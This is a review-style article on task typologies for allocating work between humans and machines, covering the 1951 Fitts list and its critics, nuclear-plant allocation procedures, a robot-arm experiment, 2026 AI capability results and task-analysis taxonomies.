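# Task typologies for assigning work to humans or machines

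## What it means to assign a task to a human or a machine

Task typologies are classifications of work. Designers, regulators and managers use them to help decide whether a person, a machine or both should do a given task. The decision comes up wherever a machine could plausibly take over work that people now do, whether in a cockpit, a hospital or an office with access to an AI model. Human factors engineers, who fit equipment to the people who use it, call this decision function allocation.

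The modern literature begins with air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked which functions of a future control system should go to human operators and which to machines. They included a short list of what each did better, which engineers now call the Fitts list. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set out a step-by-step procedure for nuclear control rooms in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They did so partly because an earlier search of military projects had found no case where control functions were allocated systematically across a whole system, even though Defense Department rules required it. In labour economics, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) sorted the tasks inside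 jobs into routine and non-routine ones to explain how computers had changed the demand for skills. Later economists scored occupations for their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could assist with or speed up their tasks. From 2025 researchers began to ask which work should go to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work on a computer with little supervision. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compares such agents with human workers in a range of occupations and proposes dividing the work between them step by step. In *Human Tool* (2026), the software allocates the work and calls on a person when it needs one.

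### Functions, tasks, demands and capabilities

A function is something a system must achieve, described without specifying who or what achieves it, such as keeping a house warm in winter. A task is a piece of work with a goal that a particular person or machine does to carry out a function. For example, a person might get up at six to light the boiler. A thermostat carries out the same function through a different task, reading the air temperature every minute and switching the boiler on below nineteen degrees.

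A task demand is an ability, resource or condition that a task requires for acceptable performance. Heating a house, for example, requires a temperature reading accurate to about a degree, attention through the night, and some idea of who will be home the next day. Capability is what a person or machine can do under stated conditions, and it is distinct from reliability. A resident who can turn the boiler down before leaving for work may still forget on some mornings. A task typology sorts tasks into kinds, and a taxonomy does so by stated rules, often in a hierarchy.

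The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (2012), which its staff use to judge the human side of reactor designs, defines function allocation as assigning responsibility for functions to personnel, to automation or to a combination of them. Designers must allocate the functions first and only then analyse the tasks that fall to people, since those tasks don't exist until someone assigns the functions to humans. Schemes for AI tend to start with tasks that people already do, which risks mistaking the human way of doing something for the only way. For example, people design logos by hand in drawing software, but a program could in principle produce one from code. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* leaves open whether agents should get better at the programmed route or at imitating the human one.

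Functions are also hard to define cleanly. Some systems theorists tell designers to state a function without implying any solution. Pulliam and colleagues thought this unrealistic, because people can only imagine future capabilities in terms of technology they already know. The function "produce steam", for example, already assumes a certain kind of plant. They added that most systems can be divided into functions in more than one way, and that no single division is correct. This is a problem for typologies, because two competent teams could divide the same system differently before comparing humans with machines, and so reach different allocations.

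### The chain of reasoning

Nearly every scheme follows some version of the same steps: describe the task, list its demands, compare the candidates against those demands, apply a rule, and check the result. Few schemes cover all of these steps, and the families of schemes differ mostly in which ones they include.

| Link | In the heating example | Schemes that mainly supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task | Keep the rooms near nineteen degrees from October to April | Task analysis, task taxonomies |
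| List its demands | A reading good to a degree, attention at night, knowledge of the household's plans | Taxonomies of abilities and demands |
| Compare the candidates | The thermostat never sleeps; the resident knows that guests are coming | The Fitts list and its successors, exposure scores |
| Apply a rule | Give each part to whichever does it better, unless cost or law forbids | Nuclear procedures, cost models |
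| Check the result | See whether the resident still notices when the boiler fails | Simulator trials, studies of people working with automation |

Scales of automation and schemes that split a task into stages widen the range of answers a rule can return, so that a designer can hand over part of a task, or all of it subject to approval. They don't have their own rows in the table.

In an example from the NRC's guide, a pump stops and the plant needs a response within seconds. Operators are unlikely to recognise the stoppage and act in that time, so a machine is better suited to the function. It is therefore automated, under the rule that functions should be automated where the requirement exceeds human ability and error is likely. Few cases are this easy to decide. Besides human and machine abilities, the guide lists existing practice, operating experience, regulation, technical feasibility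 and cost as grounds for an allocation, and it gives no weights for any of them.

Assigning a task usually takes many decisions. *Human Tool* breaks a complex task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones, with an allocation decision at each level. A job that looks impossible to automate as a whole may contain many parts that are easy to automate, and one that looks easy may contain parts that are hard.

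Many problems with typologies come from treating one step in assigning work as if it were the whole process. A list of machine strengths contains no rule for acting on it, and a high exposure score does not settle what an employer should do about the job. The step most often missing is the last one, testing the allocation. According to Pulliam and colleagues, earlier procedures produced only an untested hypothesis about the right allocation, and their own main addition was a set of tests, with a return to the start if the hypothesis failed. They did not think better data would reduce the process to a formula, because designers cannot identify all the variables, let alone measure them, and many of the choices trade safety against cost. "There is no cookie cutter," they write, and the final basis is expert judgment, which the process organizes and opens to criticism.

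### Whether a machine can, whether it does better, and whether it may

Discussions of automation often merge three questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether it would do the task better than the alternatives, and whether people should allow it to. Home heating illustrates how they differ. An electricity company's software can turn down thousands of thermostats when demand peaks, and it would very likely save more energy than the residents would by themselves. Whether the company may lower the heating in someone's home on a cold night is a question of consent, however well the software works.

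Pulliam and colleagues ask in separate steps whether automation is mandatory, technically feasible and preferable, with matching steps for human performance. A regulation can require a machine as well as forbid one. They report an ever-present tendency to "automate to the limits of affordable technology" without asking whether a function ought to be automatic. In other words, designers asked whether a machine could do the work and assumed that using one was permitted and preferable.

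Whether a human or a machine is "better" at a task depends on the measure. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* found that people produced higher-quality work and that agents were far more efficient, so the better choice depends on whether the customer is paying for quality or efficiency. Those were the agents of 2025, and the size of each gap will have changed a good deal since, but comparing newer agents with people still requires choosing a measure. The answer can also change with conditions, so Fitts and colleagues recommended testing systems until they break down. A human operator who cannot match an automatic system on an ordinary day may still outperform it in a disaster. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of how organisations divide work, converts everything into a risk-adjusted cost per unit of time. This gives a single number to compare, provided one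 accepts that all the relevant risks can be priced.

The software in *Human Tool* calls on a person under three conditions, which follow a similar division with one addition. It calls for capability when a task needs something like novel reasoning or physical action, for authority when safety, privacy or ethics requires explicit human responsibility, and for information when the task depends on expertise, private constraints or preferences that the AI can't access. An information gap looks like inability, but it may be fixed simply by telling the software what the budget is. Stronger models should reduce the calls for capability, but there is no reason to expect them to reduce the calls for authority, because those don't result from a lack of skill.

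### The possible answers

Assigning a task can mean giving it to a human, a machine, or both together, switching it between them as conditions change, or redesigning the work so that nobody has to do it.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* uses fractions to describe whether humans, machines or both do a task. Here $q$ is the fraction of the task that a given human does, and $q'$ is the fraction that a given AI agent does. An allocation is human-only if every $q'$ is zero, AI-only if every $q$ is zero, and hybrid if at least one $q$ and at least one $q'$ are above zero. The total cost is the sum of each participant's risk-adjusted cost, weighted by its fraction. This is useful for budgeting, but the fractions don't show which part of the work each side does. If an AI drafts every letter and a person corrects it, the fractions could be the same as if the two wrote alternate letters, but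 the two arrangements would fail in quite different ways.

Sharing the work also doesn't determine who is in charge. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on earlier literature to distinguish work allocation, the degree of automation and human control. It cites the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. The thermostat is an example, since it does nearly all the work of heating but the resident can easily override it.

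Switching means that the allocation changes during use. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* (2025), a literature survey by NRC staff, describes a scheme for a person and a robot who assemble a device together. An algorithm first divides the tasks using estimates of what each one demands. The system then monitors completion times and errors, gives the robot more to do if the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, and returns to the original division once the person recovers.

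Redesigning a system to remove the task is the option people forget most easily, because the question "human or machine?" seems to rule it out. A well-insulated house, for example, needs very little heating for anyone to control. In large light water reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the core gets hotter, a physical property that prevents a runaway reaction without any action by an operator or control system. The NRC staff review distinguishes such inherent characteristics from passive safety features, which engineers build to use gravity or the natural circulation of water. Passive features need no operator when they are needed, but a maintenance worker can disable them by leaving a bypass valve closed. In that case the redesign has moved the human task to a different person at a different time, and an analysis of the control room alone would miss it.

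A single event can involve several ways of assigning tasks. When a tube ruptures in a steam generator, the reactor will probably shut down automatically, and the operator shuts it down if the automatic system fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, although automation could also do this. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without anyone controlling the flow.

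### Why errors in both directions matter

Pulliam and colleagues observe that designers who think only about equipment tend to automate whatever is easy to automate, including tasks that people do better, and to leave the crew with the tasks that burden it most. So a plant can have too much automation in some tasks and too little in others.

With too much automation, operators may be unable to follow events or control the plant effectively when they have to step in. Fitts and colleagues had already urged great caution in assuming that people can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over if it breaks down. They suggested that engineers consider having machines monitor people instead and stop them from making dangerous mistakes. With too little automation, people attend to unnecessary chores or hold responsibilities they cannot meet. An operator who has only seconds to respond to a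 stopped pump, for example, will probably fail however conscientious he is. Keeping a person on the job is therefore not always as cautious as it seems.

Both kinds of error are hard to undo because the allocation is soon built into the hardware and software, which is a large part of the case for deciding early and openly. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) argues for an explicit allocation stage near the start of design that involves the eventual users, relies on evidence and uses the language of risk. Risk is a sensible way to discuss the decision because the two errors seldom do equal harm. For example, a thermostat that ignores a resident's wishes causes an uncomfortable evening, while a resident who forgets the boiler in a hard frost may come home to burst pipes.

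The NRC asks designers to review together all the functions they have assigned to people, including monitoring the automatic systems and taking over from them, because functions that are reasonable individually can interfere with one another when the same person has to perform them all.

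## Lists of what humans and machines do better

The oldest and best-known tool for comparing people with machines is the Fitts list, which takes up part of one page in the 1951 report on air traffic control. In paraphrase, Fitts and colleagues thought that humans appeared to surpass the machines of their day in the ability to:

1. detect very small amounts of light or sound
2. perceive patterns of light or sound
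3. improvise and use flexible procedures
4. store very large amounts of information for a long time and recall the relevant facts when they matter
5. reason inductively, from observations to a general principle
6. exercise judgement

They thought that machines appeared to surpass humans in the ability to:

7. respond quickly to control signals and apply great force smoothly and precisely
8. perform repetitive, routine tasks
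9. store information briefly and then erase it completely
10. reason deductively, from given premises to what follows from them, which includes calculation
11. do many different things at once

Even the report's own summary differs slightly from this. It has twelve abilities, because it separates speed from power, and it lists "memory" where the main text has judgement. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and many wrote their own versions. Taken literally, such a list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and colleagues, however, called their comparison a starting point and said they needed much more specific information before anyone could work out the best division of labour.

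### The reasoning behind the statements

Fitts and colleagues wanted to forecast what people would do in a future control system. The system could be fully automatic, automatic with human monitors, semi-automatic with people performing certain critical functions, or run by human controllers with much better displays and computers. To help planners choose, they drew on what psychologists then knew about human ability. Some of that knowledge came from experiments, but they admitted the rest was little better than informed opinion.

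Their evidence was firmest for the senses. The eye can see a match flare fifteen miles away on a dark night, and the ear was far more efficient at low energies than any microphone of the time. For perception, they pointed out that people recognise their own cars in almost any light, from any angle and under varying amounts of dust, a versatility that engineers had not built into any instrument.

They argued that people are more flexible because they try many kinds of solution, whereas a machine tries only as many as its designer planned for. To illustrate this, they asked readers to think of all the ways the same paragraph could have been written. They thought judgement depends largely on memory. An experienced controller facing a new kind of emergency can draw on similar ones she has seen or heard about. Their example of induction was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. They thought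 many of the later refinements probably came from deduction, at which computers were already faster and more accurate than people.

Some measurements supported the machine side of the list. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin. Machines also make fewer errors in routine work and don't get bored. People find it hard to clear their minds of information they have just been using, and it can be hard to tell whether they took in a fact, which is why controllers ask pilots to confirm critical information. When using their highest intellectual abilities, people work as a "one-channel computer", on one problem at a time.

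### The cautions that came with the list

Engineers have cited the list far more often than they have read the pages around it, which explain why Fitts and colleagues doubted that people could monitor automatic machines. During long periods of inactivity, people become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. Even someone who responds to an alarm cannot decide sensibly without knowing the traffic situation at that moment and just before it. Fitts and colleagues concluded that human tasks should keep people active and be interesting in themselves. Railways had already divided the work this way, with men moving the traffic along and automatic machines guarding against collisions. The committee chairman, Morris Viteles, noted in his foreword that readers might dispute the point about monitoring, and the report lists it as a hypothesis that researchers still had to test.

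This caution is hard to reconcile with the list. A designer who applies the eleven statements literally will automate the routine work and keep a person for rare events that require judgement. That person then spends most of the day watching the machine, which is close to the job Fitts and colleagues thought people did worst.

They also expected people to lose skills they seldom used. Pilots who routinely rely on the autopilot or automatic landing equipment may get worse at flying and landing manually. They did not think automation would remove human error, since people still have to calibrate and maintain the equipment, and their mistakes can have the same consequences as an operator's. They mentioned cost, training and how many years a person can last in a job, but left them out of the comparison.

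Finally, they limited every statement in the list to "present-day machines" and wrote that nobody could foresee what machines people would build.

### Whether people and machines are comparable

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued against comparing people with machines at all. He began with a complaint from two experienced practitioners, Swain and Wohl, that ten years of work had brought the field no closer to a method for allocating functions than Fitts's article had. Jordan thought the mistake was describing people in terms that also fit machines, though he did not dispute the lists' facts. He reasoned that if a person is comparable to a machine, a machine can replace that person, so designers try to remove people from the system. He preferred to see the two as complementary, since people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are consistent but inflexible, and he thought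 a design should combine them.

Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues (2002) proposed a revised list, the "Un-Fitts list", in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*. They objected that the original list dwells on human shortcomings and encourages designs that merely compensate for them. Their version begins with the limits of machines. A machine has little sensitivity to context, and it can recognise a change or an anomaly only within the categories its designers gave it. It needs people to keep it aligned with the situation, to keep it stable when the world changes, and to repair its categories.

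This advice is useful to a designer who has already decided to combine people and machines, but it often leaves open who should do what. For example, telling an engineer that a computer and a controller should work as partners doesn't settle which of them will set the landing order. It is also hard to describe how two things complement each other without comparing them. The Un-Fitts list implies that people notice changes in context better than machines do, which is the same kind of claim as the eleven from 1951 and just as likely to go out of date. Some later critics reject the question of who does what altogether, because handing over part of a task changes the part that remains.

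Several writers have stated a paradox closely related to Jordan's objection. An engineer can build a machine to do any task that someone can describe exactly, and the machine will probably do it better than a person would, so the only tasks left to people are those they do by means nobody can describe or understand. The human half of the list is then a record of what psychologists have failed to explain. Fitts himself accepted something like this in 1962, when he wrote that the inability to build a machine that matches a person at some function only shows our ignorance of the psychology. In the same paper he said he had fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

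Defenders of the list reply that it assigns induction, improvisation and judgement to people because nobody could describe these abilities in mechanical terms. That is a fair reading of the 1951 report, but it seems to me to concede that the list reflects ignorance about how these abilities work.

 

The paradox also assumes that someone must write down the rules for a task before a machine can do it, which is no longer true. Engineers train a neural network to recognise faces by giving it examples and a measure of error, and they often cannot describe exactly how the finished network does the job. So if nobody can explain how people do something, that is no longer much reason to expect that only people will do it. It now matters more whether engineers have enough examples, or a good enough way of scoring attempts.

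### The list as a scientific theory

Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou have defended the list, arguing that it makes more sense as a scientific theory than as a method, because it explains and predicts which functions designers automate. They judge it by six criteria from cognitive science: whether its assumptions are plausible, its explanation agrees with what is known, people can understand it, it is simple, it fits the observed data, and it predicts new data.

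The strongest arguments for a list of what humans and machines do better are that it is simple and describes existing systems fairly well. The list applies to almost anything, while more elaborate models tend to cover one narrow application, such as when to delay messages to a busy driver, and need intricate calculations that may not hold outside the laboratory. In existing systems, as in the list, computers usually collect the data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose faults, plan and decide.

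However, the list's accuracy in describing past automation does not justify using it to decide what to automate next. Pulliam and colleagues complained that designers automated as much as affordable technology allowed, so a theory that predicts designers' choices will also predict their mistakes. The fit may also be partly circular, because systems designed with the list in mind will naturally resemble it, and in 1997 Older, Waterson and Clegg reported that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating functions. De Winter and Dodou say that the theory's aim is not to guide engineering decisions, yet its central regularity, "if the machine surpasses the human, the function must be automated", is worded as an instruction. Designers usually want that instruction. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper on methods for nuclear plants, looked for techniques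 that do more than describe the roles people and automation will play.

De Winter and Dodou also argued that the list holds up over time. They acknowledged that computers had overtaken people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces, but they thought it was still people's role to see the bigger picture, reason inductively and improvise. This defence combines a general claim, that work tends to go to whoever performs it better, with eleven particular claims about who that is. The general claim could stay true for a very long time, but people can't use it to assign work unless the particular claims are up to date.

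### An experiment with a robot arm

Engineers who split physical work between people and robots have often assumed that the list's logic applies. Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested it on a simplified version of blending, the job of grinding damage off a surface such as an aircraft fan blade. A robot arm held a tool with handlebars for the participant above a flat monitor showing three dark rectangles of "damage". Pressing the tool on a rectangle wore it away. Forces below 5 newtons had no effect. Above that, damage cleared faster as force increased, up to 40 newtons, when a fully damaged pixel took two seconds to clear. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which they called overblending.

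The work has two parts, moving the tool to the right position and pressing with the right force, so there are four ways to divide it between a person and a robot. Twenty-six people, 22 of them men, did five trials of each, with the order balanced across participants. Mol and colleagues asked them to finish as quickly as possible with minimal overblending. When the robot did both parts, the participant supervised. The researchers made the robot stray off the damage at fixed points, and it went on overblending unless the participant pressed a button in time.

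In the table, the usefulness ratings are averages and the other figures are medians. A pixel holds 100 points of damage.

| Who moves the tool / who presses | Time (seconds) | Overblending (points) | Usefulness of the system (−2 to 2) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person / person | 110.0 | 0 | 0.18 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person / robot | 112.9 | 21 | 1.04 | 29 | 18.5 |
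| Robot / person | 109.3 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot / robot | 90.7 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 10 | 4.5 |

Mol and colleagues predicted that people would do better when they moved the tool and the robot pressed than the other way round, and they were largely right. This split produced significantly less overblending, and participants found it more useful, more satisfying, less frustrating and less physically demanding. The two splits took about the same time. Mol and colleagues suggest that when the robot chooses the path, people have to react to movements that may conflict with their own. Participants also lost much more of their sense of autonomy when the robot controlled position than when it controlled force, though the autonomy questionnaire was new and the researchers advise caution with it.

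The comparison with unaided people gives the list less support, because neither split was significantly better than a person working alone, on time or on overblending. The fully robotic arrangement was the fastest of the four, about 19 seconds faster than unaided work. Mol and colleagues write in their discussion that it also had the least overblending, but the medians do not support this. Its overblending was more consistent, however. A quarter of its results were above 8,156 points, compared with 11,866 for unaided work. Some of the robot's overblending came from errors that the researchers had planted.

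Mol and colleagues take the results as support for the list's principles, but that depends on treating tool positioning as a matter of human dexterity and adaptability. The 1951 report, however, credits machines with smoother, faster and stronger movements. The rectangles were already marked and the robot followed a preset path, so the task needed little human perception or judgement. Someone applying the list literally might well have given the robot both parts, which would have been the right choice for speed. On a real fan blade, somebody has to find the damage and decide how much metal to remove, so the person's contribution might be worth more.

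The experiment better supports the narrower claim that when a person and a robot have to share a task, it matters a good deal which part each gets. Sharing can be worthwhile even without a gain in speed or accuracy. Participants found the work less physically demanding when the robot pressed, and rated that arrangement as more useful and satisfying than working alone. However, the sessions were short, and people who blend metal all day might weigh these things differently.

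### The eleven statements in December 2026

All five statements about machines still hold if "machines" means any combination of hardware and software an engineer chooses. Computers respond, calculate, do repetitive tasks, run operations in parallel and erase their memory far better than they did in 1951. But not every machine has all of these strengths. A language model can give different answers to the same request, make mistakes in a long calculation unless it passes the work to an ordinary program, and let irrelevant material from earlier in a conversation affect its reply. In these respects it resembles the humans in the list. A designer who wants uniform routine work may still do better with conventional software, or with a model that uses it.

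None of the six statements about humans still holds without conditions. The one about detection was probably the easiest to overturn. Instruments can now register single photons, and Fitts and colleagues had already noted that machines could respond to wavelengths people cannot sense. The statement about perceiving patterns took longer to overturn. Software now matches or beats people at many well-defined recognition tasks, including recognizing faces, though it can still fail in unfamiliar settings.

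Public opinion on these points had shifted more than a decade ago. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, presented all eleven statements to 249 engineering students and to 2,948 people in 103 countries recruited online. The respondents thought that machines surpassed humans in detection, perception and long-term memory. They were mostly right in these three cases, although a survey of beliefs cannot establish that.

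Fitts and colleagues used long-term memory to mean both storing facts and recalling the relevant one at the right moment. Search engines and language models now do this for an enormous range of written knowledge, although a language model may invent a fact it lacks. People keep an advantage in unrecorded knowledge, such as a colleague's habits or how a particular runway behaves in the rain. That advantage comes from access to information, so it shrinks whenever someone writes the information down.

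The 1951 argument about improvisation no longer works. A language model can rewrite a paragraph in as many ways as requested, and it can attempt solutions its designers did not plan. In a more demanding example, OpenAI released an AI proof in October 2026 of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. The proof is not evidence about whether machines can improvise with objects and people in a real emergency.

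Induction is harder to assess, partly because mathematical proofs are an imperfect test of it. "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company's unreleased model had produced solutions or progress on 372 problems. "New Math from OpenAI" (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) puts the number of problems it received at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. A finished proof is a deduction, which the list assigned to machines, but finding one requires guessing which ideas will work, and in 1951 that was a job for people. Such guessing is still some way from what Fitts and colleagues meant by induction, which was forming new principles from masses of data.

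"TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested research decisions by having Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This is evidence of both induction and judgement, since the model had to decide what was worth testing and what the results meant. Experiments in AI research run on computers and return clear measurements, so the result could be different in a field where experiments are slow or ambiguous. Even so, the general claim that people are better at induction no longer holds.

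Forecasting also provides evidence about judgement. "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future" (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results" (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

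Forecasting tests part of what Fitts and colleagues meant by judgement, which is weighing past cases that are similar but not identical to the present one. A forecasting question is precisely worded and eventually has a definite answer, but a controller in an emergency may have to work out what the question is, with seconds to act and some of the information missing. The results do not show that a machine would match the controller there, though they do show that "judgement" is too broad a category for deciding whether a human or a machine should do the work.

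### How designers use the list now

NRC staff looked for the list's influence in research published after 1983. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* reports that few papers cited the list outright, but its influence was easy to see. Nearly all the papers on keeping people involved in automated work held that humans should retain authority over decisions, and that only humans should make high-risk decisions. Machines should get the routine and monotonous work, unless the operator has too little to do or needs the practice.

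The staff attribute this agreement to the limits of current machines, which they believe cannot develop and exercise judgement and expertise. The forecasting and research results of 2026 weaken that explanation, at least outside the control room. The staff suggest that the list may no longer have a role if people and machines both become suited to more and more tasks, but they conclude that designers can still start from the benefits and limitations of each.

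Many of the frameworks in the review also give perception and identification to machines, though the 1951 list gave perception to people. Designers have therefore already moved some of the list's human tasks to machines, but they still reserve decisions for people. A designer who reserves a decision because people have better judgement now needs evidence that this is true of that particular decision.

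## Describing a task by what it demands

Before testing whether people make a particular decision better than machines do, someone has to work out what the decision requires. A word like "judgement" is too vague for that. Psychologists and engineers have developed more precise ways to describe a task, though mostly to train people, select them or design their equipment. Some of these descriptions suit machines much less well than others.

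### Dividing the work by its goals

The usual starting point is hierarchical task analysis, which began in the 1960s as a way to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Older time-and-motion methods recorded a worker's movements, which revealed little about jobs that were mostly monitoring machinery and thinking. Annett (2003), who helped create hierarchical task analysis, describes it in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* as a search for the points where performance fails or could fail.

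The analyst starts from the goal of the work rather than from what workers do, because people often reach the same goal in different ways. She divides the goal into sub-goals, and those into smaller ones. Each unit in the resulting tree, which Annett calls an operation, has a goal, an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows whether the action succeeded. A plan specifies when to carry out the operations under a goal. It can be a fixed sequence, a choice between operations, or an instruction to do several at once. At a supermarket checkout, for example, entering a price divides into five operations, and the cashier chooses among them by noticing whether the goods are loose and whether the bar code is missing or fails to scan.

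A hospital pharmacist who checks a prescription has the goal of releasing only medicines that are safe and suitable for the patient. As a simplified illustration, an analyst might divide the work into four operations:

1. Read the order: find out which medicine the doctor wants, for whom, how much and how often.
2. Compare the dose and interactions: check the dose against published limits, and the medicine against the others the patient takes.
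3. Judge unusual cases: decide what to do when the order breaks a rule or no rule covers the patient.
4. Authorise release: approve the medicine for delivery to the ward.

The plan is to do the reading and comparing for every order, judge the case only if the comparison turns up a problem, and authorise release once the pharmacist is satisfied. An order for far more morphine than most patients could tolerate might be a typing error, or might be right for someone who has taken opioids for months, so the pharmacist has to treat it as an unusual case.

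An analyst could keep dividing these operations almost indefinitely. Annett and Duncan proposed in 1967 that the analyst stop when the probability of failure multiplied by its cost, *p* × *c*, is acceptably low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pharmacist misreads one order in 10,000 at an average cost of £500, and misses a dose or interaction problem in one order in 500 at an average cost of £2,000. The expected cost per order is then 5 pence for reading and £4 for comparing. A hospital that accepts up to 50 pence for each step would leave reading whole and divide the comparison, perhaps into checking the dose for the patient's weight, adjusting it for poor kidney function and looking for clashes with other medicines.

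Those probabilities are for a pharmacist, however, and a machine may need a more detailed analysis. Annett points out that training novices takes a far more detailed analysis than studying experienced operators, because performance depends on the operator as well as the system. A pharmacist seldom mistakes last year's order for today's, but an AI model that receives the whole patient record might do so often enough that finding the current order should be a separate step.

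Experienced workers may not know what their own task demands. Annett recalls a case where skilled operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked some of their sources of information showed that they were unknowingly using the sound of the machinery rather than the sight of the product. An engineer who had relied on interviews might have designed a replacement machine that had a camera but no microphone.

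Hierarchical task analysis suits allocation because its operations can describe either a machine's work or a person's. In a study of air traffic control, Crawley broke the work down only as far as tasks that controllers could recognise and rate as especially demanding or satisfying, which gave him a basis for considering which ones to automate. But the method doesn't include a list of the kinds of demand a task can make, so the analyst has to find one elsewhere.

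### Four bases for classifying tasks

In 1967 the psychologist Edwin Fleishman began a project for the US Defense Department to produce such a list. Research on human performance had accumulated without common terms, so a finding about one task could be safely applied only to nearly identical tasks. Wheaton's report for the project, *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance* (1968), followed the psychologist Hackman in setting out four bases for classifying tasks, along with objections to each. Fleishman and Marilyn Quaintance later brought the project's work together in *Taxonomies of Human Performance* (1984), which describes the same four bases.

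An analyst can classify a task by the behaviour she observes. Berliner and colleagues (1964) grouped verbs for this purpose under four processes: perceptual ("reads", "inspects"), mediational, meaning the thinking between perceiving and acting ("compares", "calculates"), communication ("informs", "requests") and motor ("presses", "adjusts"). Such verbs are easy to apply to a person at work, but the level of detail is arbitrary. The same action can be described as adjusting a volume control, adjusting a control, or just adjusting. Hackman's deeper objection was that researchers usually want to know how a task affects behaviour, and they can't find out if they have defined the task by that behaviour. Anyone allocating work has a similar problem, because a person and a program may behave quite differently while doing the same job.

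An analyst can instead list the processes a person must go through to do the task well, whether or not anyone can see them. R. B. Miller's list includes scanning, identifying relevant cues, interpreting them, short-term and long-term memory, decision making and problem solving, and a physical response. This comes closer to stating what the task demands. Miller conceded that the definitions were ambiguous and hard to quantify, and that the results depended on the user's skill.

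A third way to describe a task is by how much of each ability it requires. An ability here is a lasting trait of a person, such as finger dexterity. Two tasks that require similar levels of each ability should produce similar performance, even if they look nothing alike.

Finally, she can describe properties of the task itself that don't depend on who does the work, such as how many signals arrive, how fast, and what the instructions are. A task has endless properties, so somebody has to choose which to describe. Wheaton thought this approach, combined with a specification of the operator, might be a convenient place to start. In a later report from the same project, *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, Farina and Wheaton (1971) pursued it as a way to predict performance. It is also the most natural of the four approaches for comparing people with machines. "Two hundred orders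 an hour, a tenth of them without the patient's weight" (invented figures) means the same thing to a pharmacist's manager and to a software engineer. But the description doesn't specify which abilities the person or the machine would need.

Wheaton also separated classes that differ in kind from classes that differ in degree. The distinction matters for allocation because an analyst who records only that a task involves memory can't tell whether a candidate has enough of it. She needs to know how much the task demands, and of the four bases, Fleishman's abilities went furthest towards providing that amount.

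### From laboratory tests to 52 abilities

Fleishman derived his list of abilities by giving large numbers of people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The statistical method, factor analysis, produces a set of factors and numbers called loadings, which show how closely each test is linked to each factor. The researcher then looks at what the tests with high loadings have in common and names the factor. "Control precision" is the factor behind tests that call for fine muscular adjustments, such as positioning a lever quickly but exactly. Wheaton worried that researchers use their own judgement to name factors that are defined mathematically. Someone who rates a task from the name and a short definition may not know what the original tests shared.

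To rate a task, a judge first decides whether it requires the ability at all. If it does, she marks on a seven-point scale the least amount of the ability a person could have and still perform the task without error. Familiar tasks at various points on the scale serve as examples. *The Fleishman Job Analysis survey* describes how this research led to a survey for rating the abilities that jobs require. O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, includes 52 abilities in the same tradition: 21 cognitive, 9 physical, 10 psychomotor (for controlling and handling objects) and 12 sensory (including speech perception). It also describes the tasks in each occupation, and economists have used these descriptions to estimate exposure to AI.

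### Skills, rules and knowledge

Fleishman's scales measure how much of an ability a task requires. In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three ways a person can control their actions.

Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. The person responds to continuous signals from the surroundings and usually can't explain how she does it. In rule-based behaviour she recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, which she may have learned from experience or instructions, or worked out earlier. She can normally report the rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. She has to state the goal, think of possible plans, and test them, either by trying them or by predicting their effects from her understanding of the system.

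Rasmussen used the operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that had a serious accident in 1979, to illustrate how hard it is to move from following rules to reasoning from knowledge. One operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to the emergency procedure, which assumed the kinds of accident the designers had anticipated. Another described trying to decide which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. The operators needed to stop treating the gauge readings as cues for a procedure and use the same readings to reason about the state of the plant.

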